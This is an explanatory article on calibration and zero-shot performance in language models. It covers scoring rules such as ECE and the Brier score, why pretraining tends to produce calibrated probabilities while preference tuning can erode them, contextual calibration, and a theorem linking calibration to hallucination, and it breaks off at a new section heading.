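# Calibration and zero-shot performance in language models: why training that improves one can harm the other

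## What calibration and zero-shot performance are

A large language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text and answers questions by generating text from those probabilities. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Zero-shot performance is how well a model does a task when the request includes no worked examples. Training that makes a model usable without examples tends to worsen its calibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured both on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Before this training, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 answered 63% of the questions correctly, and the average gap between its confidence and accuracy was about 7 percentage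 points. The chat version answered 69% correctly, but the gap grew to 17 points.

### Scoring a set of confidences

The standard definition comes from weather forecasting. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, called a forecaster well calibrated if, of all the events to which he gives a probability of 30%, the share that happen in the long run is 30%. The definition applies to a group of forecasts and never to a single one, so nobody has to settle what the "true" probability of rain was last Tuesday. For a model that picks an answer Ŷ with confidence P̂, where Y is the correct answer, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

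P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

No finite test can check every value of p. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare the accuracy in each bin with its average confidence. A plot of accuracy against confidence, bin by bin, is a reliability diagram. A calibrated model lies on the diagonal, an overconfident one falls below it, and an underconfident one rises above it. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

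ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is the set of answers in bin m, N is the number of answers in all, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. The Brier score does without bins. It averages the squared distance between each stated probability pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Suppose model A gives 100 answers, each with 90% confidence, and 70 are right. All 100 answers fall in one bin, so the ECE is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20. The Brier score is the average squared error. Each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the total and each wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the score is (0.7 + 24.3) / 100 = 0.25. Now suppose three more hypothetical models give the same 100 answers with different confidences.

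| Model | Confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on every answer | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| B | 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| C | 90% on 60 answers (54 right), 40% on the other 40 (16 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| D | 99% on those 60 answers, 80% on those 40 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.79 |

Model B is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless, because it gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its average accuracy, and a user can't tell which thirty answers to check. Dawid made the same point about a forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every morning. Model C is just as well calibrated, and its confidence also separates safer answers from riskier ones. The last column measures that separation with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher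 confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it is the same for D as for C, even though D's confidences are badly inflated.

The Brier score responds to both properties, and a verification note from ECMWF, the European weather-forecasting centre, splits it into three parts accordingly:

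Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is a penalty for miscalibration, and resolution is a reward for confidences that separate cases where the event is more likely from cases where it is less likely. Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens, so it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for all four models. Resolution improves the scores of C and D by 0.06 each, but D's inflated confidences add a reliability penalty of about 0.07, so D scores slightly worse than B, whose resolution is zero.

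There is a deeper difference between the Brier score and ECE. A scoring rule is proper, in the definition that Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, use, if a forecaster can expect no better score than the one she gets by stating her real belief. It is strictly proper if every other statement does worse. The Brier score passes, as a line of algebra shows. If an answer has probability q of being right and the model states p, the expected penalty is

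q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

and only p = q brings the first term to zero. ECE fails. Model C could replace its 90s and 40s with a flat 70 and still have an ECE of zero, having thrown away everything useful in its confidences. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, raise this weakness: a model can push its ECE towards zero just by predicting its overall accuracy. A low ECE is therefore weak evidence on its own, and the Brier score beside it is worth a look.

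Weather services cared about this long before language models existed. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters at the US Weather Bureau could not improve by hedging. His version adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern figure. In his example of ten forecasts, with rain on three of the occasions, a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42, and the actual forecasts did better, at 0.19.

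A model can also be accurate and miscalibrated, as some neural networks already were before chat models existed. Guo and colleagues compared a small 5-layer image classifier of an older design with a 110-layer one on pictures in 100 categories. The deeper network made fewer mistakes, but its ECE was 16.5%, while the small one's was 4.9%.

ECE figures from different papers are seldom comparable, though comparisons within one paper are much safer. Guo and colleagues used 15 equal-width bins and counted only the probability of the model's chosen answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense used 10 bins and counted the probabilities of all four options, three of which are always wrong.

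### From pretraining to a chat model

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the data. The model reads a huge collection of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The loss is 0.69 when the model gives the actual token a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 when it gives it a probability of 0.01, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. This loss is the logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper.

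The result is a base model. Many developers now add a further stage, called mid-training, on selected material. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes 7.1 trillion tokens of pretraining followed by about 100 billion tokens weighted towards science and reasoning, and counts both stages as base-model training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 100 to 500 billion tokens as typical for mid-training and describes the stage as preparation for reinforcement learning. A "base" model in a recent paper may therefore have had more training on selected material than one from 2022.

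A base model continues text. Given a bare question, it may well answer, but it may also write more questions, since many documents are lists of questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calls this state "knowledge without behavior". Post-training supplies the behaviour, usually beginning with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect example requests with good responses and train the model to predict the responses, using the same cross-entropy loss as in pretraining but much narrower data.

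Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the objective. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the usual recipe, it starts from an instruction-tuned model, which writes several responses to each request. People rank the responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Training then adjusts the language model to maximise

expected reward − β × (divergence from a reference model),

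where β sets the price of drifting away from the reference, commonly the instruction-tuned model itself. The gain in usability was large. People preferred the responses of InstructGPT, OpenAI's model of 2022, to those of much bigger base models working from a prompt. A cheaper relative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on the preferred and rejected responses directly and needs no separate reward model.

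Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) suits tasks where a program can check the result, such as a sum with a known answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the method under that name, kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with an automatic check, and ran this stage after preference tuning. According to *What Broke & Why*, developers of reasoning models and agents often skip preference tuning and apply RLVR directly to an instruction-tuned model.

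*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) distinguishes pretraining and supervised tuning, which minimise a proper loss, from DPO, which does not. RLHF and RLVR belong with DPO, since rewarding only the response does not train the model to keep its probabilities calibrated. Many papers, including the one by Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, use "instruction-tuned" for a model that has been through all of post-training, so a loss of calibration in such a model could come from any of the later stages.

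### Prompts, chat templates and temperature

A zero-shot prompt contains only the request. A few-shot prompt puts several solved examples, typically five to twenty, before the request, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its weights. For a base model, the examples convey both the task and the form of the answer, and they also help calibration. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic's base models of up to 52 billion parameters on BIG Bench, a large collection of tasks. Calibration on its multiple-choice questions was typically good zero-shot and improved when the prompt included five examples. Comparing a base model given examples with a chat model given none therefore changes both the model and the prompt.

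Chat models add another complication, the chat template, which is a fixed set of special markers that show where the user's turn begins and where the assistant's reply should start. Post-training usually introduces the template, so a base model has generally not been trained on it. Any measured difference between a base model and its chat version may come partly from the template, unless the experimenter also runs the chat version without it.

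Temperature acts later, when the model turns its raw scores into probabilities. If zₖ is the score for option k, the probability at temperature T is

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Take three options with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 2 they flatten to 51%, 31% and 19%, and at T = 0.5 they sharpen to 87%, 12% and 2%. As T grows all the options approach equal probability, and as T falls towards zero the top one takes everything. The ranking never changes. A program that always picks the most probable option will pick the same one at every temperature, so it is possible to alter a model's confidence a great deal without changing any of its answers. (A program that draws its answers at random from the probabilities has no such guarantee.)

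### Where to read a model's confidence

A weather forecaster announces one number. With a language model, researchers have at least three places to look.

Token probability is the most direct measure, the probability that the model assigns to the answer itself. In a multiple-choice test, this is the probability of a single option letter. For longer answers, researchers multiply the probabilities of successive tokens and often take the geometric mean, so that length alone does not lower the result. In free text, probability is also spread over different wordings of the same answer. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of the first US president, who could be named as "Washington", "George Washington, the first US president" and so on. A low probability for one wording therefore need not mean low confidence in the fact. Lettered options avoid this problem, which is one reason so much of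 the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests.

P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced, adds a second step in which the prompt shows the question with a proposed answer and asks whether that answer is true or false. The experimenter then reads the probability of "true". Verbalised confidence is simpler, since the model writes "80%" or "fairly sure" in its reply. It is often the only one of the three measures that an ordinary user can see.

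These readings can differ widely, even for one model on one set of questions. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense asked models about each of the four MMLU options in turn. The 4-billion-parameter base version of Google's Gemma 3 had an ECE of 0.02 by P(True) and 0.46 by stated percentage. Even the ECE of 0.02 makes the model look better than it was. One option in four is right, so a model that gave 25% to every option would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.1875. Gemma's Brier score was 0.188 because its P(True), like model B's confidence, hardly separated right options from wrong ones. The 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 had nearly the same ECE by P(True), 0.03, but its Brier score of 0.10 shows that its P(True) did help separate them.

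Published comparisons of the readings conflict as well. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review that found verbalised confidence less reliable than token probabilities and more prone to overconfidence. Other researchers have found verbalised confidence better calibrated in chat models. Part of the conflict comes from procedure, as *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) showed with five open chat models and four question sets. Kim and Kang held each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they read its token probability. The average token score was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set under the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 under the original prompt.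 In 8 of the 20, changing the prompt reversed which reading had the lower ECE. A claim that a model "is overconfident" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which reading it rests on and what prompt came before the answer.

In this literature, "calibrated" can mean either that a model is right as often as its confidence implies or that it matches its training distribution. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses the second meaning when it compares how often a model generates a fact with how often that fact occurs in natural text. Most misreadings of the subject come from confusing the two meanings.

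## Why pretraining produces calibrated probabilities

Pretraining lowers the cross-entropy loss on the next token, and calibrated probabilities are a by-product. The usual explanation is that cross-entropy is strictly proper, so the true probabilities, which are calibrated, give the lowest possible loss. This can't be the whole explanation, because real models' loss is well above that minimum.

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple case in which minimising a proper loss doesn't produce calibrated probabilities. Half of the cases belong to class 0, with a measurement x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half belong to class 1, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The two classes are equally likely when x is between −1 and 1, and the class is certain everywhere else. Logistic regression can only fit an S-shaped curve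 to this data. The curve with the lowest loss gives class 1 a probability well above 50% at x = 0.9, where the true probability is 50%, and well below 100% at x = 1.1, where the true probability is 100%. Predicting 50% for every case would be perfectly calibrated but would have a higher loss.

Błasiok and colleagues prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no remapping of its probabilities would lower its expected loss. Suppose that only 60% of the events to which a model gives 70% actually happen. Replacing every 70% with 60% then lowers the loss. If 70% of them happen, no other value would lower it. A model can therefore be calibrated even if its predictions are far from the truth and its loss is above the lowest possible. Logistic regression cannot compute the remapping it would need, but a deep network can with a few more layers. Błasiok and colleagues therefore argue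 (informally, at this point) that a network should be close to calibrated once training has made the easy reductions in loss.

To produce calibrated probabilities, training has to reduce the loss on new data, not only on the training data. This helps explain why the image classifier that Guo and colleagues tested was overconfident. Developers trained such classifiers until they fit a small set of pictures almost perfectly, and cared more about the error rate on new pictures than about the loss. A language model trains on so much text, often only once, that its training loss is nearly the same as its loss on new text. Its developers also watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, as *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* points out.

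### The rescaling argument

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply the same idea to whole strings of text. Let p(x) be the probability of the string x in the training distribution and q(x) the probability that the model gives it. Pick a threshold t, and let A be the set of strings to which the model gives more than t. The model's total probability for the set is q(A), and the share of training text that falls in it is p(A). The miscalibration δ is the gap between the two:

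δ = |q(A) − p(A)|

Now multiply the probability of every string in A by a factor s, and leave the other strings alone. The probabilities no longer add up to 1, so divide them all by their new total:

Z(s) = s × q(A) + 1 − q(A)

The loss is the average of −log q(x) over the training distribution. Dividing by Z(s) adds log Z(s) to the loss on every string. Multiplying by s takes log s off the loss on the strings in A, which make up a share p(A) of the text. After rescaling, the loss is therefore

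L(s) = L(1) − p(A) × log s + log Z(s),

and its slope is

dL/ds = −p(A)/s + q(A)/Z(s).

At s = 1 the model is unchanged, so Z(1) = 1 and the slope is q(A) − p(A), which has absolute value δ.

Suppose a model gives 80% of its probability to strings in A, while only 60% of the training text falls there. Then δ is 0.2 and the slope is +0.2, so a smaller s lowers the loss. The loss is lowest at s = 0.375, where the model gives A exactly 60% and the loss is about 0.10 lower than before. At a local minimum, rescaling can't reduce the loss any further, so δ is zero, and a model that training has brought close to a minimum should have a small δ. Kalai and colleagues add the condition that the model must be flexible enough to approximate the rescaling. Otherwise it could be stuck at a minimum even though rescaling would lower the loss, like the logistic curve.

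The conclusion covers only one threshold, which Kalai and colleagues set at 1 divided by the number of plausible false strings, so it doesn't show that pretrained models are calibrated in general. A model could give too much probability to its most likely strings and too little to others above the threshold, and the two errors would cancel. ECE would detect this because it checks many levels of confidence. A model can also have a δ of zero without distinguishing true strings from false ones. If it gives every plausible string the same probability, each one gets less than the threshold, because there are more plausible strings than false ones. The set A is then empty, so both shares are zero and δ is too.

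δ compares the model's probabilities with frequencies in the training text, so it measures generative calibration rather than the truth of any statement. Kalai and colleagues use it as one term in a lower bound on how often a base model generates falsehoods. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model's confidence in an answer matches its chance of being right.

### Multiple-choice questions, with and without examples

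Kadavath and colleagues measured calibration in base models of 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. Their prompts labeled the answer options (A), (B), (C) and so on, and they took the probability the model gave each letter as its confidence in that option. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and it also improved when the prompt included five examples instead of none. The largest models were well calibrated on MMLU, on logic problems and even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that play on common misconceptions. Within BIG Bench, however, the models were not noticeably better calibrated on the tasks where they were more accurate.

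The result depended heavily on the format. Calibration was worse in BIG Bench's default format, which lists the options without letters and requires the model to write out its choice in full. The failure was more serious when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy on MMLU fell sharply, and even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely. Twenty examples in the prompt did not help. When "none of the above" is an option, the model has to judge whether each of the other options is correct, not just compare them with one another.

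P(True) tests that kind of judgement directly. When the proposed answers came from the question set, the largest model's P(True) was well calibrated, apart from some overconfidence near 0% and 100%. Judging its own answers was harder, and without examples in the prompt its P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically near 50%. Adding examples largely fixed the calibration but had much less effect on how well P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones. Part of the base model's good calibration therefore comes from the prompt. Kadavath and colleagues also drew the examples at random from the test questions, and for BIG Bench from the same task they were testing, which a user with a new kind of question could not do.

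In *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that examples could also make calibration worse. They tested Meta's first LLaMA models, from 7 to 30 billion parameters, with zero to eight examples. With the first few examples, accuracy and calibration error usually both rose. The table shows the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy, followed by its ECE, on five of the eight question sets.

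| Question set | No examples | One example | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 61%, 0.08 | 93%, 0.16 | 96%, 0.08 |
| CB (does a passage support a claim?) | 50%, 0.07 | 70%, 0.31 | 80%, 0.18 |
| OpenBook QA (science) | 39%, 0.04 | 56%, 0.23 | 66%, 0.19 |
| Commonsense QA | 36%, 0.05 | 59%, 0.23 | 65%, 0.29 |
| AG News (topic of a news story) | 37%, 0.26 | 83%, 0.04 | 86%, 0.05 |

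A single example raised the ECE on six of the eight sets, with AG News one of the two exceptions. By the eighth example, the error had fallen again on SST-2 but was still far above its starting point on the two question-answering sets in the table. The recovery is less certain than the initial rise, because a fuller set of results in the appendix gives the same model an ECE of 0.29 on SST-2 with eight examples, while the main results give 0.08. Both sets of results show the initial rise, and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models show both the rise and the recovery on SST-2.

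The low errors in the first column are not impressive, because most of those accuracies are poor and the model's confidence may be no more useful than that of the hypothetical model B. On AG News, Zhang and colleagues also measured the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which measures how widely they are spread. It was 3.9 without examples and 0.65 with one. Four topic labels can't produce an entropy above 2, even if all four are equally likely, so without an example the model must have been spreading much of its probability over words that were not labels. The first example shows which words count as answers, and the model's confidence rises from 21% to 82%.

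This suggests one reason the two groups disagree. Kadavath and colleagues put the lettered options in every prompt, so the permitted answers were there even without examples. The SST-2 prompt that Zhang and colleagues used ends with "Sentiment:" and doesn't list "Positive" and "Negative" as the permitted answers, so the first example has to show the format as well as the task.

The studies also used different numbers of examples. Kadavath and colleagues tested only zero and five, so they would have missed a peak at one or two. On four of the eight sets, Zhang and colleagues had the model write an explanation before it answered, while Kadavath and colleagues measured the probability of the answer letter without one. Once a model has written an argument for option C, a high probability for "C" partly reflects that argument. On Commonsense QA and OpenBook QA, the two larger models had confidence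 above 80% in nearly all their answers, right or wrong.

Scoring probably doesn't explain the difference in results, because both groups used ten bins and counted only the model's top answer. But the models and questions also differ, and Zhang and colleagues did not rerun the lettered BIG Bench tests, so how much each difference contributes is unknown. They did show that the content of the examples matters as well as their number. The 7-billion-parameter model classified 95% of the film reviews correctly when given eight different examples (ECE 0.06), but 82% when given one example repeated eight times (ECE 0.11).

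### From tokens to meanings

Option letters are a special case because one token is the whole answer. A free-text answer can be worded in many ways, and calibrated token probabilities do not obviously produce calibrated confidence in its meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by researchers at Apple, explains when they should. The researchers ask the model the same question 50 times at a temperature of 1 and group the answers by meaning, using another language model where the wording varies. The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. If 35 of the 50 answers to a question about the capital of France mean Paris, the confidence is 70% and the model counts as right.

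The theory extends the rescaling argument. Take all the questions on which the model has 70% confidence in its top meaning, and suppose that it is right on only 60% of them. Multiply the probability of every wording of the top meaning by s, and renormalise. The algebra is the same as before, and at s = 1 the slope of the loss is

confidence − accuracy = 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10,

so a slightly smaller s would lower the loss. The factor s can differ from one level of confidence to another, which removes the restriction to a single threshold. The team proves that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no rescaling of this kind would lower its loss.

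A language model generates one token at a time. To make all the Paris answers slightly less likely, it has to adjust the probabilities of its first token, which requires an estimate of how likely it is to end up answering Paris. A base model should therefore be calibrated over meanings if it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts to write, even if it can't identify the correct answer. A model with access to such estimates provably needs only a small additional computation to rescale the probabilities of its answers. The argument still assumes that pretraining finds every adjustment that is easy to learn, which has partial theoretical support.

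The team predicted from this that base models should be calibrated when they answer directly, and that reinforcement learning, DPO and step-by-step reasoning can each break that calibration. It then ran more than 650 evaluations on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models with fewer than a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as large ones, whereas Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved with size when models answered with option letters.

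Many of the chat versions were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. Their post-training varied, so the team also compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one after supervised instruction tuning, and one after both instruction tuning and DPO. The DPO model was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, since only DPO abandons the proper loss, but the comparison covers only one model family.

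Step-by-step reasoning broke calibration even in base models, and in an unexpected direction. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the most common of a base model's 50 answers was almost always right, but it often won by a modest margin. If 30 of the 50 chains of reasoning reach the same answer, the confidence is 60%, and if such answers are nearly always right, the model is underconfident. The mechanism accounts for the failure, because a model that has to work through a problem cannot predict its final answer in advance. (If it could, the working would be pointless.)

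Zhang and colleagues instead found overconfidence when their base models wrote an explanation before answering. The results probably conflict because the two teams measured confidence differently. Zhang and colleagues used the probability of the answer at the end of a single explanation, when the explanation had already determined the answer, while the Apple team counted how often separate chains of reasoning agreed. The same model could be overconfident by the first measure and underconfident by the second.

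The most direct test of the theory is whether a model can learn to predict the distribution of its own final answers from the question alone, which can be checked without knowing the correct answers. The team gave five base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, a small amount of extra training to make this prediction for GSM8K problems. They did this for one-word answers, full sentences and step-by-step solutions. The models were well calibrated where they could learn to predict accurately, and calibration was worse where they couldn't. This is better evidence for the mechanism than the reliability diagrams alone, which other explanations might fit equally well.

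Comparisons with chat models are limited in two ways. Every prompt in these experiments contained five examples, so the results don't show whether a base model is calibrated over meanings when it receives only a question. The theory also covers only questions that resemble the pretraining data and whose answers are mostly correct in that data. The team would expect poor calibration on TruthfulQA, where common text is often wrong, although Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration there with lettered options.

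Calibration can depend heavily on how closely the test matches the training. Kadavath and colleagues used a cross-entropy loss to train models to predict whether they would answer a trivia question correctly. The predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions, but they were consistently far too low on a task that asks for the missing last word of a passage, until the training included that task too.

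### Contextual calibration

Work on base models also uses the word "calibration" in another sense, which directly concerns zero-shot performance. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that the accuracy of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, varied widely with the prompt. Reordering the same four examples could raise a 2.7-billion-parameter version's accuracy on film reviews from 54% to 93%. The paper traced this variation to biases towards labels that were frequent in the prompt, labels near its end, and words common in pretraining text. When the model sorted encyclopaedia entries into 14 equally common categories without any examples, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

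To correct the bias, they first replace the text to be classified with something empty, such as "N/A", and record the model's label probabilities. An unbiased model would give "Positive" and "Negative" 50% each, but with one prompt GPT-3 gave them 61.8% and 38.2%. They then divide the label probabilities for each real input by those for the empty input. Suppose a review gets 58% for "Positive" and 42% for "Negative". After the division the scores are 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10, so the answer changes to "Negative", whereas adjusting the temperature can't change which label scores highest.

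The gains were often large. On AG News, the accuracy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 rose from 44% to 74% without examples and from 61% to 86% with four. In other cases there was little or no gain, and on film reviews with eight examples, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 95.3%. The choice of empty input can also introduce a bias. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of a task where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. Putting "N/A" in both places makes the two texts match, which biases the model towards "yes".

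Zhao and colleagues say explicitly that this differs from calibration in the statistical sense, and they report accuracy, not ECE. The two are still connected. With one of their film-review prompts, GPT-3 would have been right 94% of the time if it had called a review positive only when it gave that label a probability above 68%, instead of above 50%. Reviews between those thresholds must have been mostly negative, so the probabilities were also miscalibrated in the statistical sense, even though GPT-3 was a base model without post-training. Some of a base model's zero-shot weakness therefore comes from a bias in its probabilities, and a user can remove much of that bias without training the model.

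## Why calibration to the training data forces some false statements

A model that matches the frequencies in its training text will generate some falsehoods, even if every statement in that text is true. Kalai and Vempala proved this for arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. Their example is a post about what a woman named Alexa Wilkins had for lunch last Tuesday, where she had it and why. The web has many such posts, so a model that predicts text well has to give some probability to posts about people and lunches that aren't in its training data. Almost any such post the model makes up will be false.

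Most of the experiments so far measured a model's confidence in its answers, but the theorem concerns only generative calibration.

### Factoids and generative calibration

Kalai and Vempala use "factoid" for any arbitrary and plausible piece of information, true or false. Facts are the factoids that the source of the training data sometimes states, and hallucinations are all the others. They consider documents that the model writes without a prompt, and count only the factoid in each document, not its wording. Calibrated token probabilities would not be enough here, because trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, are naturally calibrated on tokens but mostly write gibberish.

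Let p(y) be the probability that a document from the source states factoid y, and g(y) the probability that a document from the model does. To check calibration, put all the factoids with the same g(y) into one group. The model is calibrated if the average of p(y) in every group equals the g(y) that its members share. Its miscalibration is half the sum, over all factoids, of the difference between g(y) and the group's average p(y), ignoring signs. (Real models rarely give two factoids exactly the same probability, so the working definition groups similar ones into bins.)

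Suppose there are only four factoids. A, B and C are true, D is false, and the training data happen to include A and B but not C. The table compares the source with three hypothetical models.

| | A | B | C | D (false) | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0% | |
| Copying model | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0.20 |
| Hedging model | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Uniform model | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 |

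The copying model never generates a falsehood, but it is not calibrated, because it states A or B every time while the source does so only 80% of the time. The hedging model assigns 20% of its probability to factoids it has not seen. Nothing in the training data distinguishes C from D, so it splits the 20% equally between them and is wrong 10% of the time. A model that put all 20% on C would be both calibrated and truthful, but only by luck. The uniform model is also calibrated, but it is wrong more often than necessary.

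Half of the reserved probability goes to true statements if there is one falsehood for each unseen fact, but almost none does if there are a million.

### What the training data leave out

The hedging model has to know that unseen facts make up about 20% of the source. Statisticians call this share the missing mass, and a method from Alan Turing, which I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates it from the training data alone. Take one sample out of the data and check whether any of the remaining samples states the same fact. None does exactly when the fact appears only once. The share of samples whose fact appears once therefore estimates the chance that the next sample will state something new. Kalai and Vempala call it the monofact rate:

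monofact rate = (number of facts that appear exactly once) / (number of training samples)

If ten samples give Einstein's birthday four times, Marie Curie's three times and three other birthdays once each, the rate is 3/10. For any distribution of facts, the estimate's error shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of samples.

The denominator of the monofact rate counts samples, not distinct facts, which matters when the result is put into words. Kalai and colleagues write that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Suppose the training data include eight people's birthdays 12 times each and two people's once each. Then 20% of the facts appear once, but the monofact rate is 2/98, or about 2%, and the theorem's lower bound on the hallucination rate is no higher than that.

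### The bound

The proof requires four assumptions. First, each document contains at most one factoid. Second, the training data contain no errors. Third, falsehoods far outnumber facts, just as the foods a person didn't eat for lunch on Tuesday far outnumber the ones they did. Fourth, given the training data, all unseen factoids are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in the source.

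Kalai and Vempala intend the setting to be ideal, so errors in real data would only add to the falsehoods. They acknowledge that some complications of real text, such as documents with several facts, might make hallucination rarer. The fourth assumption is the most restrictive. It fails even in the lunch example, because learning what someone ate on Tuesday rules out every other lunch for that person on that day. A weaker version lets an unseen factoid be up to r times as likely as the average one, but it multiplies one of the correction terms by r.

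Let M be the monofact rate, R the number of facts divided by the number of falsehoods, n the number of training samples and ε the chance that the bound fails. Corollary 1 of the paper is then

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 3R/ε − √(6 ln(6/ε) / n)

With a million samples, a monofact rate of 0.2, a million falsehoods per fact, no miscalibration and 99% confidence (ε = 0.01), the third term is 3 × 0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0003 and the last is about 0.006. At least 19% of the documents the model generates must then contain a falsehood. The next table changes one or two of these numbers at a time.

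| Miscalibration | Falsehoods per fact | Training samples | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.19 |
| 0.10 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.09 |
| 0.20 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | none |
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 364 | 1,000,000 | none |

The bound falls by the same amount as miscalibration rises. A model with a miscalibration of 0.20 might never generate a falsehood, as the copying model shows, but it might also generate many, since the theorem sets only a minimum. The last row corresponds to birthdays, which have 364 wrong dates for every right one. That ratio is too small for the 2023 theorem to give a useful bound at 99% confidence, although birthdays are now the example people use most often to explain it.

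### Why the bound holds

The proof first shows that a calibrated model must give unseen factoids almost as much probability as the source does. Calibration lets the model average probabilities within a group, which can move some probability from unseen factoids to seen ones if the group contains both. Very little can move this way, because seen factoids are so few compared with unseen ones. A miscalibrated model can reduce the probability of unseen factoids further, but at most by the amount of its miscalibration, which is why that amount is subtracted from the bound.

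Each unseen factoid has the same tiny chance of being true, so only a tiny amount of the model's probability for unseen factoids is expected to fall on true ones, whether the model spreads that probability thinly or puts it all on one guess. Kalai and Vempala then turn this statement about averages into one that holds with high probability, which introduces the division by ε. The square-root term covers the error in the Good–Turing estimate.

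They also show that this minimum cannot be raised much in general. For example, a program could memorise the training facts and generate a random one of them most of the time. With a probability equal to the monofact rate, it would instead pick at random from all the factoids it has not seen. This program would be useless as a language model, but with enough data it would be almost perfectly calibrated, and it would hallucinate no more often than the monofact rate.

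A low loss alone would not force a model to make false statements. If a base model is changed to write the word "yay" 99% of the time and a normal document the other 1%, it hallucinates less than 1% of the time. Its loss rises by at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, per document, which is small compared with the information in a long text. But the modified model is badly miscalibrated, because "yay" almost never appears in the training data. Applying the rescaling described earlier to "yay" would remove the added loss, so ordinary training would push the model back towards calibration and hallucination.

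It is much less certain how close real base models come to generative calibration. Kalai and Vempala note that GPT-4's base version was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam, but they acknowledge that this is a different property from generative calibration. Measuring generative calibration in a large model may be intractable, because the model can express each fact in an enormous number of ways.

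### From generating text to judging it

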